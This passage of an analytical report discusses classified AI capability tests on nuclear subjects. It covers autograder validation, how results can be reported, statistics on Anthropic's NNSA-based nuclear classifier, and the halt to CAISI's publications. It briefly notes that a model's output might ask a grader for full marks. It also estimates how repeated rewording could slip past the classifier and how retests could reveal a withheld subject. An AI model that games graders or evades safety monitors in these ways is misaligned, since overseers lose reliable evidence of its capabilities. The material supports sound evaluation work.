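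Livermore's one success in one attempt is likewise consistent, at the same level of confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent. That supports Frank's reluctance to say that any three physicists would have succeeded.

### Autograders on the classified system

A test with 87 items and 20 attempts at each produces 1,740 outputs. At ten minutes per output, one expert would need 290 hours to grade them, and two independent graders would need 580 hours in total. An autograder could probably grade them overnight, but it has to run on the classified system because it reads the answer key.

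With a good rubric, the autograder does not need expert knowledge, since most of its work is comparing an output with the key. It must recognise the same answer in another form, since a model might write "39 parts copper to 11 parts tin" instead of "22 per cent tin". It must also reject a confident explanation of the wrong figure and ignore any request for full marks in the output.

To validate the autograder, cleared experts grade a sample of real outputs by hand, settle their disagreements, and compare their grades with the autograder's. The sample should include many near misses and exclude any outputs used to tune the autograder's instructions. The experts should also measure its error rates on right and wrong outputs separately, because if only 5 per cent of the outputs are right, an autograder that fails everything is 95 per cent accurate but never identifies a right answer. The experts'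 agreement with one another is a sensible standard for judging the autograder. If two experts have a kappa of 0.39, nobody should expect the autograder to match either of them much more closely.

Public evidence on autograders for nuclear subjects is thin, and the Los Alamos study of civil nuclear questions left this comparison for later.

The nearest published check involving the NNSA is of a classifier that Anthropic built from the agency's list of warning signs. Anthropic ran it on hundreds of synthetic prompts and had the NNSA confirm its labels. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct overall. Those figures imply that about 73 per cent of the test prompts were concerning, whereas Anthropic says that nuclear conversations of any kind are rare in real traffic.

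The company doesn't give the exact number of prompts, but if there were 300, only about 81 were benign, and no false alarms in 81 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6 per cent. Suppose the true rate is 1 per cent and one conversation in 1,000 is concerning. Of 100,000 conversations, the classifier would flag about 95 concerning ones and 999 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. After deployment, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second program cleared them by reviewing flagged conversations together.

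Sorting conversations by topic is also easier than judging whether a technical answer is right, so the 96 per cent figure is weak evidence of how well an autograder would do. Anthropic's check of the classifier is more useful as an example. Some of its red-teamers sent deliberately worrying prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and it flagged them. A classified test can check an autograder in the same way, by slipping known right and wrong answers into its queue.

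The team can then have its experts check only some of the outputs. Suppose the autograder passes 90 of the 1,740 outputs. The experts read all 90, which removes the false passes, and a random 300 of the 1,650 that it failed. If they find no correct answers among the 300, the autograder has probably wrongly failed no more than about 1 per cent of the 1,650, or 16 outputs. Reading these 390 outputs takes the experts 65 hours.

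## Getting usable results out of a classified test

After a classified test, the graders know which outputs were right and why. The developer has to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards, but most of its staff are allowed to see only what a classification reviewer clears to leave the classified system. The result can take four main forms, listed from least to most informative.

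| What leaves the classified system | What the developer can do with it | What its uncleared staff cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Release the model or hold it back | How close the model came to the limit, and on which subject |
| Risk band | Match safeguards to a rough level of risk | What put the model in that band |
| List of warning topics | Monitor conversations, write filters and train refusals | Whether the model answers correctly on any of the topics |
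| Report with a classified addendum | Check how the test ran, and let cleared employees read the outputs and grades | Which output was right or wrong, and why |

### Verdicts and risk bands

The evaluator and the developer should agree before the test on what the verdict means. "Pass" could mean that the model met the safety standard or that it answered enough questions to be dangerous. "Over the limit" and "under the limit" are clearer.

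Suppose a developer in the country where bell-casting is secret learns that its model is over the limit. The test covered ten subjects, and only one caused the result. The developer can hold the model back or block all ten subjects. It could also block five, ask for another test, and keep halving the list, which would identify the subject in at most four more tests. If each test takes 90 days, the developer would learn what the evaluator withheld within about a year. The evaluator therefore has to limit retests if the subject must stay secret, and otherwise might as well name it at the start.

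Outsiders can do even less with a verdict given without reasons. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* covers a non-nuclear case from June 2026. The government in effect told Anthropic that its new model, Fable 5, was not safe for public use. A Wall Street Journal reporter said on the programme that officials feared users could get around the model's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, but he had few specifics. Officials may have told the company more, but the public could not judge whether the decision was justified.

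A risk band is more useful if the developer has decided in advance what to do for each band. It might release a model normally in the lowest band, add monitoring in the next, restrict access in the third and withhold the model in the highest. The developer needs the evaluator's help to choose these measures, because it cannot see how dangerous the answers in each band are. The evaluator could also give separate bands for how much was correct and how much was missing from public sources, since a model that repeats public information needs different treatment from one that goes beyond it.

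Developers can easily read too much into a change of band. If a model has an even chance on each item of an 87-item test, and the boundary lies between 43 and 44 correct answers, two tests of the unchanged model would put it in different bands about half the time. A developer that had added a safeguard between the tests might see a drop to the lower band and think the safeguard had worked. It would be safer to relax restrictions only after two results in the lower band.

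### Topic lists and classified addenda

Engineers can work from a list of warning topics, which might include "composition of bell metal in more detail than the handbooks" and "cooling schedules for large castings". They can look for conversations on those topics without learning that the foundry uses 22 per cent tin.

The expert who writes the list has to decide whether to include every sensitive topic or only those on which the model answered correctly. A list of only the correctly answered topics works as a set of grades. The full list reveals much less about the model, but the developer cannot tell from it whether the model knows all of the topics or none of them. The full list is better for monitoring because it also covers subjects that the next model may learn. A reviewer still has to check the whole list, since an expert's selection of topics can itself be revealing.

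In a report with a classified addendum, the unclassified part can describe the test and the addendum can contain the outputs, grades and reasons. Most of the developer's engineers will read only the unclassified part, so it should give the model version, the settings, the tools available, the number of items and attempts, and how often the graders disagreed. It could probably also state how many outputs the model refused to write or cut short, since counting those doesn't require the answer key. If a third of the outputs stopped mid-sentence, the engineers would know that the installation was faulty.

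The addendum helps only if the developer has employees with the right clearance, a need to know and an approved place to read it. These employees can learn which output was right and why, but they cannot simply tell uncleared colleagues what to fix, because an instruction to block a particular alloy, for example, would point to the answer. They can instead agree with the reviewer on an unclassified instruction, such as restricting all detailed questions about bell metal. This gives the developer a workable fix, but the engineers who carry it out cannot judge whether it is too broad or too narrow.

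### The Anthropic and NNSA classifier

The best-documented product of a classified AI test is the nuclear classifier that Anthropic announced in August 2025. The classifier is a program that labels conversations with Claude as concerning or benign.

Anthropic's nuclear classifier is based on a list of indicators that the NNSA wrote after its year of red-teaming Claude. The indicators separate worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. An Anthropic official told WIRED that the list was controlled but not classified, so the company's technical staff and other companies could use it.

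Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and then had to test it. The NNSA could not share classified examples, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations, so they used invented prompts. The NNSA supplied some, Anthropic generated hundreds more from them, and the classifier labelled each one. The NNSA then checked whether the labels matched the expected ones. Anthropic made changes in response and repeated the cycle.

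None of this required the NNSA to say whether a nuclear fact was correct. Labelling a question about the foundry's tin content "concerning" does not reveal the percentage. The labels could still reveal it if two prompts differed only in that figure and the agency labelled the one with 22% "concerning" and the one with 20% "benign". Labelling prompts by subject avoids this problem.

The classifier therefore grades the subject and apparent purpose of a conversation, but it cannot check whether Claude's answer is right. If a user asks for the secret percentage and Claude invents a figure, a good classifier should still flag the conversation. If a user asks about the history of bells and Claude mentions the true percentage in passing, the classifier could miss it. A rise in flags may mean that more people are asking about weapons, but it does not show that Claude's answers about them are more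 accurate.

This limitation also makes the tool practical. It needs no answer key, so Anthropic can run it on ordinary servers. But a developer still needs the graded test to find out what its model can do.

### What the test figures show

The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries, with no false alarms and an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the remaining 5.2 per cent as harmless conversations marked as harmful, but later corrected this to harmful conversations marked as benign.

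The 73 per cent share of concerning prompts follows from these figures, because with no false alarms every error was a missed query:

share of prompts that were concerning = overall error rate / miss rate = 3.8 / 5.2 = 0.73.

Allowing for rounding, between about 71 and 75 per cent of the test prompts were concerning, and this share affects the overall accuracy. With the same error rates but only one concerning prompt in 100, the classifier would have been 99.9 per cent accurate. A program that labelled every prompt benign would have been 99 per cent accurate on that mix.

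According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the test used more than 300 prompts. The smallest total above 300 that fits the published percentages is 312, which would mean about 230 concerning prompts, 12 of them missed, and roughly 80 benign ones.

With 12 misses in 230, the true miss rate could be from about 3 to 9 per cent. Anthropic suggested that the system "would not flag" legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but a test with 80 benign prompts cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 4 per cent.

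These ranges also hold only if the test prompts resembled real ones, and Anthropic acknowledged that its synthetic examples were clearer than actual traffic. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had already used the test prompts to improve the classifier. If it had, the published figures are probably too favourable.

### How much the errors matter

Suppose that 1,000 of every million conversations are about nuclear subjects, and ten of those are concerning. The false-alarm rate from the test applies mainly to the other 990, because conversations about other subjects will hardly ever trigger a nuclear classifier. At a rate of 3.6 per cent, the classifier would wrongly flag about 36 of the 990 and correctly flag nine or ten of the concerning conversations, so about four in five flags would be wrong. At 1 per cent, about half would be wrong.

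Whether four wrong flags in five is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. A small team could read 45 conversations per million. But if every flag blocked the user automatically, many students and engineers would lose access for no good reason.

Missed queries also matter more when the classifier blocks conversations than when it flags them for a monitoring team. Suppose a user makes 20 attempts, each with an independent 5.2 per cent chance of escaping detection. The chance that at least one gets through is 66 per cent, and one may be enough if the classifier is the only barrier. A monitoring team would almost certainly see at least one flag. Real attempts are less independent than this, since a user who finds wording that escapes detection will use it again.

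In August 2025 Anthropic was using the classifier to monitor a percentage of Claude traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Anthropic cleared the false alarms about Middle East news using what it calls hierarchical summarisation. The context from several flagged conversations showed that users were discussing current events.

The review was a sensible remedy and needed no classified information, but it could wrongly clear a dangerous conversation that arrived among hundreds about the news. Anthropic did not report how many conversations the review cleared or how many of those decisions someone checked. The classifier caught prompts from the red-teamers, which shows that it can work on live traffic but not how often it does.

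### Critics, defenders and other developers

The sharpest criticism in WIRED came from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies. She argued that Claude had probably never learned nuclear secrets in training. If the NNSA found little, that might show only that the model knew little, not that the agency's prompts were thorough. She thought an inconclusive test and common nuclear knowledge were a poor basis for a safeguard.

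She is right that a clean result from a model that lacks the relevant knowledge is little evidence of the test's quality. Anthropic and the NNSA have not published the results, so outsiders cannot rule out that Claude was such a model. Her argument is weaker against the classifier. The NNSA's specialists knew which subjects were sensitive whether or not Claude did, and they could have written much of the list without testing Claude. A model can also be a concern without secrets in its training data, as the Livermore physicists showed when they worked from public sources.

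Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists was more sympathetic. He did not find current models very worrying in most cases, but thought it prudent to prepare because nobody knew what models would be able to do in five years. He also wanted companies to explain more clearly which risks they had in mind. Anthropic offered a similar defence, saying that it builds safeguards before the dangers arrive. This is a good argument for a cheap monitoring tool, but it isn't evidence that the tool works.

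Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could easily implement the tool. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (January 2026) mentioned classifiers as one possible safeguard and linked to Anthropic's announcement, but it named no other company that had adopted one, which is weak evidence that none had. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page says the group releases material on this subject only after expert review, so companies may be using the list without announcing it.

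The forum's January update is mostly about a different danger, the theft of nuclear material or the sabotage of civilian facilities. Its experts considered these subjects easier to study than weapons design because they believed researchers could avoid the most highly classified information. They also thought access to nuclear material was a bigger obstacle for an attacker than knowledge. The forum plans to develop tests that use no sensitive or classified information.

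A test of that kind would be much easier to report, but it would still involve some secrecy. The update states that much of the important information about facility security is sensitive or classified. Without that information, developers struggle to identify routes to harm, design tests and decide what level of ability is too dangerous. The NNSA's list helps them notice suspicious conversations but does little to help them set that threshold.

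### The halt to CAISI's public reports

In June 2026 the White House restricted CAISI, the government body best placed to publish coarse results. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, states that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. CAISI continued to test models internally.

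The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The White House spokeswoman it quoted praised Cairncross's work but did not confirm or deny the halt. The same sources said officials had told CAISI to take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Removing the announcement does not necessarily mean the agreements ended.

On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and cited CAISI's work on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Budd was responding to press reports, so his letter does not independently confirm the halt.

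The letter also points out that, under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results of the classified cyber tests with developers and researchers. A company may therefore submit a model and not receive even a verdict. The order covers only cyber tests, but a developer negotiating a nuclear test would be wise to agree in advance on what results it will receive.

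The halt appears to have outlasted its original purpose. The administration finalised its confidential testing framework in August, but *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News, still describes the centre as having stopped publishing its research. By then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The report dates Congress's questions about the missing publications to August, although Budd wrote in June.

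The centre can still publish guidance on methods. On 24 November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February on the centre's draft guidance. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI, and "uplift" is the extra ability a person gains by using it. Such guidance may help developers design better tests, but neither they nor the public can learn from it how any particular model performed.

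The halt probably has little direct effect on nuclear results, since the NNSA does the nuclear testing. But it makes CAISI less likely to publish a short verdict on a model's nuclear knowledge. Readers cannot check the grades behind such a verdict, so they have to trust whoever issues it. According to the Associated Press, officials recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others hope that the closer connection will bring it more influence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.
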